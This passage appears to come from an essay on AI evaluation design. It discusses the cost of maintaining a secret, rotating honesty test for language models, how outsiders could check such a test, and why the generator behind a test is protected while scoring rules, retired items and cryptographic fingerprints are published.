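A test like this would be expensive to maintain. Gierl and Lai cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for one traditionally written exam question, and calculate that a 2,000-question bank would cost $3 million to $5 million. If a developer releases three models a year and keeps every prompt, the honesty test needs 180 new scored families a year. At the same price per family, they would cost $270,000 to $450,000 a year for a single construct. A scenario with files and tools may well cost more than an exam question, but using language models to write drafts would reduce the cost.

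Benchmark developers already spend sums of this size, but usually only once. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, cost over $120,000, and that another benchmark set aside $500,000 for questions. A tester with less money could cover fewer constructs but cover each one properly, or run the models on its own hardware so that families last longer.

The more serious objection is that outsiders can't check a secret test. A scored family might contain a wrong answer key or count a reasonable silence as a lie, and a developer with a bad result would have no way to contest it. Outsiders can find faults in public tests, as Sileo and colleagues did in Reasoning Gym.

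Angulo and colleagues favour publishing the procedure that generates a test, so that anyone can produce fresh items. This defends well against memorised items, but it also gives developers an unlimited supply of clones to train on, so the generator is the part that most needs protection in a test meant to resist template training.

A tester can still publish the definition of the construct, the scoring rules, the practice families and every retired family. Outside reviewers can read the active families in confidence. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each family before its first use, so that anyone can later confirm that the released version is the one used to test the models. While a family is in use, though, the public has to trust the reviewers' judgement that it is fair.
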